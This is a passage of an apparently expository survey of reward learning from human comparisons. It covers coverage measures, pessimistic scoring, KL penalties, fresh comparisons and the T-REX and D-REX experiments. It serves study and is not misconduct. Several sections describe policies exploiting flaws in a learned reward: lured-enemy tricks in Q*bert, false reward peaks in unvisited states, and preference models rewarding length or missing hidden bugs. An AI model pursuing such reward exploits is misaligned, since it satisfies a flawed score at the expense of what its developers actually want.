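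This may not be a useful form of caution in preference models. A model that gives every behaviour the same score predicts a 50% chance for each behaviour in every pair, whatever that score is. Drifting towards a constant would therefore make unfamiliar behaviours look alike, but it wouldn't determine whether they rank above or below familiar ones. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which somebody has altered to mislead the network. Optimising a policy against the score can find such exceptions even if they are rare.

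### Whether simplicity or pretraining picks the right continuation

One argument for trusting the scores anyway starts from the fact that training doesn't pick a reward function at random. It has four steps:

1. Many reward functions fit the comparisons, but some are much simpler than others.
2. Training tends to find a simple one.
3. The true reward is simple in the same sense, and no rival that fits the data is equally simple.
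4. The learned score therefore stays close to the true reward on new behaviours.

The version for language models is stronger. Before training on any comparisons, a language model is pretrained on a vast amount of text, including excellent essays and people's opinions of them. Comparisons between weak essays may then only need to pick out a concept of good writing that the model already has. Here "simple" means easy to express in the model's existing concepts. An excellent essay may lie outside the support of the comparisons but well inside that of the pretraining text.

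The results on networks partly support the second step, since a straight line or a constant is simple in an obvious sense. The third step is harder to defend. In the robot example, the peaked reward has a single short formula, whereas the reward that continues in a straight line needs two. After fitting the same data, a learner biased toward short formulas would learn the peak and a ReLU network would learn the line, so they would rank the faster robot differently.

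Which of two hypotheses is simpler depends on the vocabulary used to state them, a general point that the philosopher Nelson Goodman made in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Something is "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but the two words lead to different predictions about emeralds first examined after the date. "Grue" seems artificial because its definition mentions a date. But people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen", which swaps the two colours, would have to define green as "grue if examined before the date, and otherwise bleen", so "green" would seem artificial to them.

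A preference model might learn to reward helpfulness in all answers, or to reward helpfulness in answers no better than those in its training comparisons and length in better ones. Both rules fit all the comparisons.

In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much like Goodman's puzzle. A certain polynomial differs from a sine curve by only about 1% over one full wave, but diverges rapidly beyond it. The researchers trained the same type of network on the sine curve twice. The error on the next full wave was 156% when the input was the position $x$, and 0.3% when the inputs were $\sin x$ and $\cos x$. The error inside the training range was 0.3% both times, so one could not have told from held-out data in that range which network to trust.

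Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how well any test can tell two candidates apart using noisy data from the training range. If the candidates typically differ in that range by 1% of the noise level, even 10,000 examples don't allow a test to guarantee being right more than 69% of the time, whichever candidate is true.

Goodman's own solution was that people are entitled to extend "entrenched" words, meaning those they have successfully extended before. This supports the argument from pretraining, because people write about whether answers are helpful and not about Goodman-style mixtures of helpfulness and length. A language model's concepts should therefore be closer to the raters' than those of a network trained from scratch. But concepts become entrenched through cases that people have met, so entrenchment offers less support for judging behaviours that are better than any yet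 described.

In Aguilar and colleagues' tests, pretraining biased models strongly toward certain curves, which helped only when the new curve resembled them. TimesFM, which was pretrained to forecast time series, continued the sine curve with an error of 8.9%, against 156% for the network trained from scratch on $x$. Given data from the polynomial instead, it still forecast something close to the sine curve, and its error was 99.8%. The input format also mattered. The same TabPFN model, pretrained on tables of data, had an error of 226% when its input was $x$ and 0.1% when it was $\sin x$ and $\cos x$.

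### Simplicity and human irrationality

A different objection is that the simplest explanation of what people do may be wrong about what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and playing badly, or may be losing on purpose. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the behaviour observed. This is true even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so watching for longer doesn't help.

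Preferring simple explanations doesn't help either, they argue. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanation that the person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly, is hardly longer than this minimum. Reversing both parts of the true explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what they want, also adds almost nothing to its length. A sensible account of someone's goals and biases probably needs a longer program than one in which the person makes no mistakes, because it has to specify how strong each bias is.

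Armstrong and Mindermann present that last step as a conjecture. They acknowledge that program length depends on the programming language, and that the true explanation could be the shortest in a contrived language. This is Goodman's problem again. They conclude that the learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how they plan, and they expect that a few may be enough.

Their argument is about separating goals from irrationality, not about extending a known reward to better behaviours. Standard preference models avoid most of the ambiguity by fixing the planner. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that raters choose the better behaviour more often than not, which rules out the reversed reward. But that assumption is normative, and the formula also treats raters' mistakes as random. If raters favour long answers, they may value length, or length may mislead them. "Length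 is good" is the simpler explanation, and a policy that can write much longer answers would exploit a preference model that had learned it.

Pretraining gives a language model evidence beyond raters' choices. People write about being taken in by a confident tone or wishing an answer had been shorter, and a model could learn from this how they tell their mistakes from their wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about one another's preferences and lapses, and infer that they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Pretraining may pass those assumptions on. But what people write is also behaviour, so a learner still needs a basis for giving more weight to their complaints about long answers than to their choices of them. Raters' choices between short, weak answers can't provide that basis.

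## Coverage: how many comparisons are needed and when caution pays

Assumptions about the reward determine what developers could learn from unlimited comparisons. In practice, comparisons are limited and raters make mistakes, so developers must also know how many comparisons they need to score a new policy's behaviour accurately. That number depends on coverage, meaning how well the training comparisons represent the behaviours the policy produces. If coverage is poor, developers can score unfamiliar behaviours cautiously or pay for comparisons of them.

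### Two ways to measure coverage

The simpler measure is a ratio of probabilities. If the target policy gives answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y)$ and the training data contain it with probability $\mu(y)$, coverage is

$$C = \max_y \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},$$

so a higher number means worse coverage. In the baking contest, one loaf in 500 contains olives. For a baker who puts olives in half her loaves, the ratio is 0.5/0.002, or 250. For a baker of rye bread, which the rules exclude, it is infinite. This measure treats every answer as a separate case, as if tasting one loaf revealed nothing about any other.

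The other measure is for rewards that are weighted sums of features. Kim and colleagues define coverage as the largest ratio of the weighted sum's variance under the target policy to its variance in the data, for any choice of weights. Suppose a feature has a variance of 0.01 in the data and 1 under the target policy. The information a comparison provides about the feature's weight is roughly proportional to the squared difference between the two answers on that feature, unless the choice is nearly certain. That squared difference is on average 100 times smaller in the data, so it takes about 100,000 existing comparisons to estimate the weight as precisely as 1,000 comparisons of the target policy's answers would. With equal numbers of comparisons, the existing ones give an error about ten times as large.

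The variance ratio is never larger than the probability ratio, and it can be finite when the probability ratio is infinite. Suppose the delivery robot's reward is a fixed amount per parcel. Runs in the data deliver 0, 1, 2 or 3 parcels equally often, and runs from a new policy deliver 10, 11, 12 or 13 equally often. None of the new runs appear in the data, so the probability ratio is infinite. But the reward has the same variance in both sets of runs, so the variance ratio is 1, and the old comparisons are as useful as new ones for ranking the new runs against one another.

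Measuring how far the new policy is ahead of the old one is harder. The new runs deliver 10 more parcels on average, whereas two runs in the data typically differ by about 1.6. Any error in the estimated value of a parcel is therefore multiplied by 10 when comparing the policies, but by only about 1.6 when comparing two typical runs, so estimating the gap between the policies to the same accuracy takes about 40 times as many comparisons. Zhu and colleagues similarly measure the distance between the target policy's average features and a reference point, relative to the typical differences within compared pairs. The cone test considered only the direction of a difference because it assumed faultless raters, but distance also matters when raters make mistakes.

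### Learning about an answer that never appears

These two measures explain how a preference model can correctly score an answer outside the support of its data. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 answers with 16 features each and a reward that was a weighted sum of the features. The simulation generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 answers, excluding the best one. One policy was trained by reinforcement learning against a preference model and another by DPO. Both policies gave the best answer increasingly often, while the probability of the answers that had won comparisons fell. The probability ratio for the best answer was infinite, but the 50 compared answers varied in all 16 directions, so the comparisons could determine every weight.

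Song and colleagues also simulated 500 answers with unrelated rewards, with comparisons covering only half of them. DPO again raised the average probability of the unseen answers, although the comparisons gave no evidence about any of them. A rising probability for unseen answers therefore doesn't show that training has found better ones. Training did find better ones in the first simulation because the researchers made the reward a weighted sum of features and gave the learner the right features, two conditions that developers have to assume.

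### Why the highest estimate can be the wrong choice

Even with the right features, choosing the behaviour with the highest estimated reward can go badly wrong. Zhu and colleagues give a counterexample in which the expected loss is at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. Its four options can be pictured as loaves of bread. A judge dislikes sourdough, which lowers a loaf's reward by 1, and slightly likes seeds, which raise it by 0.1. She compares seeded sourdough with unseeded sourdough about 10,000 times, and unseeded sourdough with a plain loaf only once. She never tastes the best option, a plain loaf with seeds.

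The only evidence about sourdough is a single comparison with a plain loaf. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, sourdough has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, the standard estimate gives sourdough the highest weight the fitting procedure permits, say 1.4 on a scale from −1.4 to 1.4.

| Loaf | True reward | Estimated reward after the lucky win | Lowest reward compatible with the data |
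|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain with seeds | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Sourdough | −1 | 1.4 | −1.4 |
| Sourdough with seeds | −0.9 | 1.5 | −1.34 |

Anyone who trusts the estimates picks the seeded sourdough and loses 1 point compared with the best loaf. This happens 27% of the time, so the expected loss is about 0.27. Further comparisons of the two sourdoughs would improve only the estimate for seeds. The loss persists at any sample size only because all the extra comparisons in the proof are between those two loaves. Thirty comparisons of sourdough with plain bread would almost certainly correct the mistake.

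The table's last column shows the pessimistic alternative, which scores each behaviour by the lowest reward consistent with the data. The value of seeds is known to within about 0.04, so seeds are worth at least 0.06. The value of sourdough could be as low as −1.4, because even then it would win a single comparison 20% of the time. The pessimistic rule therefore picks the plain loaf with seeds, which is the right choice even though nobody has tasted it. This works because adding seeds changes the features of a plain loaf in the same way as those of a sourdough, and the judge had compared sourdough with and without seeds thousands of times. A cautious rule can therefore extrapolate when the assumed form of the reward connects a new behaviour to well-judged differences.

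For a policy $\pi$ with average features $\phi_\pi$, the pessimistic score is

$$\hat\theta \cdot (\phi_\pi - v) \;-\; f \sqrt{(\phi_\pi - v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi_\pi - v)}.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ is the standard estimate of the weights, and $v$ is the feature list of a reference behaviour. A reference is needed because comparisons don't fix a zero point, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data. The matrix $\Sigma$ measures how much the compared pairs differed in each direction (in practice, a small constant is added to make it invertible). The factor $f$ allows for sampling error and shrinks as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. The second term is a deduction that is large when the policy differs from the reference in a direction in which the compared pairs hardly differed.

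With high probability, the policy that maximises this score falls short of the best policy by at most a multiple of the best policy's deduction. The data need to cover the best policy but not all the bad ones, because poor coverage lowers a bad policy's pessimistic score. If the data cover the best policy poorly, the same guarantee holds relative to any policy they cover well.

The guarantee still depends on the reward being a weighted sum of the listed features. If seeds improve sourdough but spoil plain bread, the true reward of a seeded plain loaf could be far below the table's worst case of 0.06. For rewards that are not linear in the model's parameters, as with a neural network, Zhu and colleagues' error bound also contains a term that does not shrink with more data. They leave open how to remove it.

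Tasks with many steps need even more data. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study a pessimistic method that learns from preferences between whole trajectories. The number of trajectories it needs grows in proportion to coverage and to the fourth power of the number of steps, so doubling a task's length can multiply that number by 16. They prove that the fourth power is unavoidable when each trajectory gets a single numerical rating. These results assume that the rewards of the steps add up. If a trajectory counts as good only when every step succeeds, as in a mathematical proof, any method may need about $2^H$ trajectories for $H$ steps, or about a billion for 30 steps, even with good coverage of each step.

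Good coverage of the best policy does not always make it possible to find a good one. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove this for learning from recorded rewards in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*. In their example, the learner knows that the true long-term value function is one of only four candidates, but may still need an enormous number of samples to choose a good policy.

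### What caution costs

A pessimistic rule rejects unproven behaviours that may be excellent. Suppose the data allow an olive loaf any reward from −4 to 10, and a familiar loaf has a reward of 1. The rule picks the familiar loaf, which avoids a loss of up to 5 points but gives up a gain of up to 9. The missed gain can be large when all the comparisons are between weak behaviours, because the features that make a behaviour excellent may hardly vary among weak ones. For example, a pessimistic preference model trained on comparisons of beginners' bread might never recommend a professional's techniques.

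Whether caution is worth its drawbacks depends partly on how many unfamiliar behaviours the policy can choose from. Suppose a thousand behaviours are equally good and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, a randomly chosen behaviour's score is correct, but the highest of the thousand scores is about 3.2 points too high. Optimising a policy is this kind of search on a much larger scale. Caution therefore matters more for training a policy than for ranking two given answers, where an error is as likely to favour one as the other.

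The value of pessimism also depends on whether somebody can test the unfamiliar behaviour. If a judge can taste the olive loaf tomorrow, there is little reason to reject it today because she might dislike it. Zhu and colleagues point out that the deduction can also guide data collection, since developers can look for the pair of answers whose difference in features the existing comparisons cover worst and ask raters to compare them. Pessimism is most useful when nobody can collect more comparisons, or when trying a bad behaviour even once would do serious harm.

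### Staying close to the starting policy

Few developers calculate pessimistic scores for large neural networks, because it is hard to find the lowest reward compatible with the data. The usual substitute is a KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Zhu and colleagues think their analysis justifies such penalties, because the answers used to train the preference model usually come from the starting policy or a similar one.

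In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove that with a KL penalty, the standard estimate needs no pessimistic correction. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the penalty has weight $1/\eta$, the best penalised policy gives each answer between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^{\eta}$ times as often as the starting policy. It therefore cannot rely heavily on answers that the starting policy almost never gives. However, the number of comparisons that the proof requires grows by a factor of $e^{2\eta+1}$, which is about 20 when $\eta = 1$ and 1.3 billion when $\eta = 10$ (a penalty weight of 0.1). The guarantee is therefore weak at a weight of 0.1, although training may work much better than the worst case.

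This result does not contradict the counterexample with the loaves, because Zhu and colleagues judge a policy by its reward alone, while Wu and colleagues subtract the penalty, which makes their best policy by definition close to the starting one. Zhu and colleagues' criterion is closer to the aim of a developer who hopes for behaviour far better than the starting policy's.

A KL penalty is also a cruder form of caution, because it depends on the distance from the starting policy and not on what the comparisons cover. Suppose a baker starts by making the four loaves equally often and the penalty has weight 1. After the sourdough's lucky win, the baker following the best penalised policy makes sourdough, with or without seeds, 80% of the time. With the true rewards, the figure would be 27%. The penalty reduces the mistake, but it restrains a move towards sourdough no more than an equal move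 towards seeds, even though the evidence about seeds is far better.

A policy can become much more likely to give a particular answer while its KL divergence from the starting policy stays small. If the starting policy gave an answer once in 220,000 times and the new policy gives it 10% of the time, the divergence may be only 0.9 nats. Song and colleagues warn that errors can therefore still grow exponentially even when the KL divergence is limited.

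Song and colleagues also find that DPO controls the divergence less reliably than reinforcement learning does. Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B equally often and never gives C, and the best policy under the divergence penalty gives A 60% of the time and B 40%. A DPO policy that gives A 30% of the time, B 20% and C 50% fits comparisons of A with B equally well, because DPO's predictions for that pair depend only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. Reinforcement learning draws answers from the current policy and applies the penalty to each one, so it would penalise C. Song and colleagues prove that DPO needs good coverage of every policy it might learn, while reinforcement learning needs good coverage only of policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting policy, provided that the preference model's scores are bounded.

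They tested this explanation by adding a KL penalty to DPO, which they computed on the policy's own answers without collecting new comparisons. On the Reddit summarisation task, with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, the divergence fell from 69 to 49 and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44% to 51%. Part of the benefit of sampling from the current policy therefore comes simply from limiting the divergence.

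### Comparing each new policy's answers

Raters who compare the policy's new answers can do more than restrain it. Kim and colleagues calculate how much this helps when the Bradley–Terry formula holds and the best policy's log-probabilities differ from the starting policy's by a weighted sum of known features. The parameter $R$ limits the total size of those weights.

In their hard case, the starting policy gives one answer nearly all the time, and each alternative is about $e^R$ times less likely. The target policy gives all the answers about equally often. Coverage then grows like $e^R$, which is about 148 when $R = 5$ and 22,000 when $R = 10$. Most pairs drawn from the starting policy contain the same answer twice, so comparing them provides no information.

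Kim and colleagues prove that any method restricted to pairs from the starting policy needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons in the worst case to estimate the weights to within $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the coverage. Halving the error takes four times as many comparisons, and the full factor of $C$ still applies. If raters instead compare each new policy's answers, the requirement is roughly the larger of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ and $C \ln(R/\varepsilon)$. The table compares the two requirements for $R = 10$. It omits constants and the number of features, so only the relative sizes are meaningful.

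| Error allowed in the weights | Pairs from the starting policy only | Pairs from each new policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

Collecting fresh comparisons in batches reduces the total needed because coverage improves between batches. The first batch still needs about $C$ comparisons, whatever the method, to contain some of the rare answers. The policy trained on it gives those answers more often, so the next batch contains more informative pairs and produces a better policy. After a few rounds, coverage is close to 1 and only the ordinary sampling error remains. However, if the starting policy would never produce an excellent answer in any realistic number of attempts, and nothing in its other answers points towards one, comparing its outputs will not lead to one.

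By choosing which answers to compare, developers could in theory keep the number of comparisons they need from depending on the starting policy's coverage. Kim and colleagues describe a scheme in which half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a fixed set of answers selected to vary every feature. The selected answers do not have to be good, and in theory two rounds are enough. But developers would have to know the features and be able to produce answers with the required combinations of them. Kim and colleagues did not test the scheme in their experiments.

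The experiments support the simpler approach. Kim and colleagues used DPO to train a language model with 8 billion parameters, either for three passes over one batch of comparisons or for three rounds with a fresh batch in each. On a benchmark of general requests, the model's length-adjusted win rate started at 32.0%. It reached 41.3% with the single batch, and 39.8%, 43.2% and 45.4% after the first, second and third fresh batches. In a summarisation task, training on the first batch alone soon stopped helping and then made the policy worse, while fresh batches kept improving it.

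### Whether anyone can judge the new answers

The theory behind fresh comparisons assumes that someone compares the improved answers correctly. Kim and colleagues state this assumption and note that if it fails, the policy will learn the preferences of whoever supplies the labels. In their experiments, other preference models supplied the labels. The results therefore show that fresh answers help when a fixed judge is available, but not that human raters could judge the answers correctly as the answers improved.

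Fresh comparisons can still be worth collecting if raters sometimes guess, although they become less informative. Suppose raters guess on half of the new pairs and follow the Bradley–Terry formula on the rest. The probability that they choose a given response is then half as far from 50%, so it takes about four times as many comparisons to measure their preferences equally well. If they guess on 90% of pairs, it takes about 100 times as many. In the example where the variance ratio was 100, fresh comparisons would lose their advantage only if raters guessed on about nine pairs in ten. Developers would still have to account for the guessing, or the preference model would underestimate the differences in reward.

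Consistent mistakes are more serious than chance errors. Raters missed the hidden bugs in the programs developers cared about, so new comparisons of those programs counted against the correct reward function. The old comparisons of simple programs were better evidence about the value of correct code. Neither better coverage nor a pessimistic score solves this problem, because the score's margin allows for chance errors and shrinks as the mistaken comparisons accumulate.

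Developers therefore have to decide whether it is safer to assume that the reward keeps the same form beyond the old comparisons or that raters can judge the new answers. The second assumption is easier to check, for instance by giving experts more time and better tools to re-examine a sample of the new pairs. If developers check after every round, raters only have to judge answers slightly better than those they have already judged reliably. If their judgement begins to fail at some level of quality, developers can stop collecting ordinary comparisons there and rely on the earlier ones, accepting the loss of coverage that Kim and colleagues calculate.

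## Robots and games trained on rankings of poor demonstrations

If developers stop collecting comparisons, they have to score much better behaviour with a model trained on the old ones. Brown and colleagues tested whether such a model can do this in simulated robot tasks and Atari games. Their algorithm, T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward Extrapolation), learns a reward from a ranked list of poor demonstrations, then uses that reward to train a policy with no further judgements. Many of the policies did far better than any demonstration. Because these tasks have a true score, the researchers could also check whether the learned reward scored the better behaviour accurately or the policy had succeeded for some other reason.

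### How T-REX works

For each Atari game, the researchers trained a policy on the true score, saved copies at intervals during training, and used these copies to record 12 full playthroughs of varying quality as demonstrations. They ranked the playthroughs by score, which gives 66 pairs. T-REX uses the order but not the scores.

Since 66 pairs are too few to train a neural network on images, T-REX cuts the games into clips. It draws 6,000 pairs of equally long clips, each with 50 to 100 observations, and labels the clip from the higher-ranked game as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, because a lucky stretch of a bad game can be better than a dull stretch of a good one, but the network has many more labels to learn from.

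A network learns from these labels to assign a reward to every observation, as in the experiments of Christiano and colleagues. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames of play.

The robot experiments used the same procedure, with 5,000 pairs of 50-step clips and the average of five reward networks. The robots were the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant. Each had to move forward as fast as possible without falling.

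### What the policies achieved

The T-REX policy beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight Atari games and more than doubled its score in four. The table gives the average score from the best of three training runs. A developer without access to the true score could not have picked that run, so the figures are somewhat inflated. The last column shows how well the learned reward predicted the true scores of games it had not been trained on.

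| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX policy | Predictions for other games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | Accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | Accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | Accurate |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | Accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | Accurate |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | Poor |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | Poor |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | Poor |

Two methods that imitate demonstrations instead of ranking them did much worse. Between them, they beat the average demonstration only once in the eight games.

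The results varied by robot. With the poorest demonstrations, Hopper travelled 15.1 units, compared with 3.7 for the best of those demonstrations and 15.9 for a policy trained on the true reward. HalfCheetah travelled 46.9 units, compared with 12.5 for its best demonstration. Ant travelled 4.9 units when its best demonstration reached 1.6. When Brown and colleagues supplied better demonstrations, the best of which reached 54.6, Ant still travelled only 7.3. A policy trained on Ant's true reward travelled 182.

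T-REX can tolerate some ranking errors. On Hopper, it still worked with about 15% of pairs in the wrong order. Ranking the robot demonstrations by when the learning policy had produced them gave mostly similar results. The researchers also asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari demonstrations. The workers' majority choices were correct for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games. In Enduro, where the choices were least accurate, its score fell from 587 to almost zero.

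### Telling extrapolation from luck

An agent can score well even if its learned reward is wrong, so Brown and colleagues plotted the return predicted by the learned reward against the true return, for runs including some far better than any demonstration. If the reward extrapolates correctly, the predicted return keeps rising with the true return beyond the best demonstration. This happened in five of the games, and the correlation was also strong for HalfCheetah and Hopper. It was weaker for Ant, which fits the poor results there.

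The researchers also looked for the screens with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. In Space Invaders, the highest-rated screen had no aliens left, although no demonstration had ever destroyed them all. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the highest-rated screen had many bricks missing and the lowest-rated had none missing. The network had evidently learned that fewer aliens or bricks are better, and this rule still held beyond the demonstrations. In Breakout it would fail once a player cleared the wall, because a new wall then appears and the screen looks just like the start of the game. The T-REX policy's average score of 221 was well short of the 432 points a wall is worth.

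Q\*bert is the clearest case of luck. The player hops around a pyramid while being chased by a snake called Coily. The learned reward predicted the true return poorly, yet the policy scored 40 times as much as the best demonstration because it found a repeatable way to lure Coily over the edge, which no demonstration had shown. With the online workers' rankings, which were right for only 76% of pairs, the policy scored 66,082, about twice as much as with the correct rankings. Such a large gain from worse rankings suggests that the score depended mainly on whether the policy found a high-scoring trick.

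Pong counts as a success in the table, but its learned reward was also wrong, favouring long games without a clear winner. This is probably because all 12 demonstrations were defeats. The first player to reach 21 points wins, so a very weak player loses quickly and a slightly better one lasts longer. A longer game therefore indicates more skill among losing players, but a strong player wins quickly. The relationship between length and quality reverses just above the demonstrations' quality range, much as the delivery robot's reward peaked just past its data.

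These plots are the best evidence that T-REX extrapolates correctly, but making them requires the true returns of the better runs, which developers rarely have outside such experiments.

### Rankings made by adding noise

Brown and colleagues then removed the need for human rankings. Their second algorithm, D-REX, starts with a few unranked demonstrations (one for each robot and ten for each Atari game) and trains a policy to imitate them. It then runs this policy with different shares of random actions. In the Atari experiments, the shares were 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX ranks runs with a smaller share of random actions above runs with a larger share, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

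This method assumes that the demonstrator is better than chance and that extra noise makes play worse. The true score fell almost steadily as noise increased. Developers without a true score could check the assumption by asking people to compare a few of the runs.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks. HalfCheetah's return rose from 188 to 973 and Hopper's from 1,168 to 2,072. However, Hopper's return varied widely between attempts, and one imitation method reached 2,700 on that task. The table shows results for the seven Atari games, again from the best of three training runs. The demonstrations differed from those in the T-REX experiments. The last column gives the score of a policy that earned 1 point for every time step regardless of what it did.

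| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX policy | Policy rewarded only for time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

The researchers included the last column to check that D-REX had learned more than a bonus for staying alive, and it outscored the bonus in every game except Pong. But the bonus alone beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert. Beating the demonstrator is therefore weak evidence of extrapolation in those games, where D-REX's contribution was the 29% to 38% it scored above the bonus. Enduro and Seaquest are better tests because a player can survive in them indefinitely by doing nothing.

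It is also hard to reveal a demonstrator's consistent mistakes by adding noise. Suppose a racing driver brakes too early at every corner. The imitation policy copies the habit, and random actions disrupt it along with everything the driver does well. Early braking is then most common in the highest-ranked runs, so the learned reward may favour it. Rankings of drivers with different habits could correct this, unlike rankings of noisy copies of one driver.

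### When beating the demonstrator is guaranteed

The guarantee discussed earlier with weighted sums comes from the D-REX paper. It requires the average demonstration to fall short of the best policy by more than the sum of the mismatch between the new policy's feature totals and the best policy's and the error term $2\|\epsilon\|_\infty/(1-\gamma)$.

Suppose the error in the learned reward is at most 0.05 in every state. The error term is then 1.0 with a discount factor of 0.9, and 10 with a discount factor of 0.99. If each step earns between 0 and 1 point, the largest possible return is 10 with the lower discount factor and 100 with the higher one, so the error term is a tenth of the maximum in both cases. If the feature totals matched, the demonstrations would only need to fall short of the best possible return by more than this, which poor demonstrations could easily do.

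As before, the difficulty is in the states that no demonstration reached. If the learned reward is off by a full point in one unvisited state, the error term becomes 20 or 200, twice the largest possible return, so no demonstration is poor enough to meet the condition. The danger is real, because a policy that finds such a state may stay there to collect the false reward. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) reports a similar problem in simulated robot arms with a method that learns from examples of behaviour with known rewards. When those examples missed regions that a policy might explore, the inferred reward sometimes had false peaks that the policy could exploit.

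Developers also can't calculate the mismatch in feature totals without knowing the best policy. The condition therefore helps to explain a success afterwards, but nobody could have used it to predict that T-REX would work in Breakout and fail in Hero. The same paper's argument that a few random comparisons are enough to determine the reward has the weaknesses described earlier.

### What the designers supplied

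Rankings of 12 games could not have determined the reward by themselves. The researchers added several assumptions, most of them based on their knowledge of the tasks.

The most basic assumption is that a run's return is the sum of the rewards for its individual states. This lets a network trained on short clips score a game far longer than any demonstration. The assumption would fail if an event's value depended on something that had happened much earlier and that the current screen didn't show.

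As with the robot looking for the exit, comparisons between equally long clips don't show whether extra time is good or bad. In the Atari experiments, T-REX and D-REX map every reward to a value between 0 and 1 before training the policy, so staying alive never lowers the total reward. This happens to suit most Atari games, and the results of the policy rewarded only for time show how much the incentive to stay alive can achieve by itself.

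D-REX policies sometimes stayed at the start screen, collecting small rewards indefinitely. Brown and colleagues solved this by adding recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this builds in some knowledge of the task, and that in a very dangerous setting doing nothing might be the best choice.

For most of the Atari clips, the clip from the better game also had to start at least as far into its game as the clip from the worse one. This avoids comparing the opening of a good game with the end of a bad one, and it favours rewards that rise as the game goes on. In Enduro, a racing game, policies trained on short clips scored no points, so the researchers compared shortened versions of whole games instead. They could tell that the change was needed because they had the true score.

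The researchers hid the score, the number of lives and other indicators, such as the oxygen meter in Seaquest, from the reward network. Otherwise the network might have learned to count the digits in the score, which would be a poor way to judge play. With the score hidden, it had to rely on objects in the game, such as bricks, aliens and cars.

In the T-REX robot experiments, the reward also included the benchmark's standard penalty for using large forces at the joints. The penalty alone did not make the robots move forward, but it gave the policy a part of the true reward that did not have to be learned from rankings.

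Someone who knew the games could have judged most of these choices in advance. In Breakout, for example, a player clearly makes progress by removing bricks. But the rankings could not have shown that this remains true for play better than the best demonstration.

### Tasks that reward more of the same

T-REX works best when better performance means doing more of what the demonstrations already show. Better Breakout players break more bricks, and better Enduro drivers pass more cars. In HalfCheetah, the poorest demonstrations showed the robot crawling, and the policy trained on them crawled in much the same way but faster. It travelled almost four times as far as the best of those demonstrations but less than a quarter as far as a policy trained on the true reward. Only the best set of demonstrations, in which the robot was beginning to walk upright, led to a nearly optimal gait.

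In Hero, by contrast, the player must get through a maze, blow up walls, kill enemies and rescue people. These aims can conflict, and the right action depends on the stage of the game. The T-REX policy scored 0, while the best demonstration scored 13,235. Brown and colleagues found the same pattern with recordings of novice human players. T-REX beat the best recording in Q\*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball, but scored 0 against 2,600 in Montezuma's Revenge and 551 against 1,360 in Ms Pacman. Both games involve mazes and competing objectives.

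Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *SPLASH!* that the HalfCheetah and Hopper robots repeat one motion, so a short clip captures nearly everything that matters. In a longer task, one clip may show a player attacking and another a player defending, and it may make little sense to call either better.

### What later work changed

Crowley and colleagues adapted D-REX to capture-the-flag between teams of boats, where a team can fall behind as well as get ahead. The rule about clip order causes trouble here when, for example, two noisy policies both lose, one more heavily than the other. D-REX may rank the end of the less noisy game, when the team is already behind, above the start of the noisier one, when the score is still level. D-REX therefore can't learn a reward that falls below its starting value.

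Their method compares whole games, sampled once every 40 time steps, and drops any pair in which the ranking by noise contradicts the game's score. It requires the learned reward to be higher at the end of a win than at the start of a game, and lower at the end of a loss, and it smooths the reward over time. They trained it on runs in which at least half of the decisions were random and the team finished no more than two captures ahead. Its predictions for better runs followed the true return much more closely than D-REX's. But the method used the true score to filter its training pairs, and the researchers did not train a policy on the learned reward, leaving that to future work. The boats they tested on the Charles River used the imitation policy instead.

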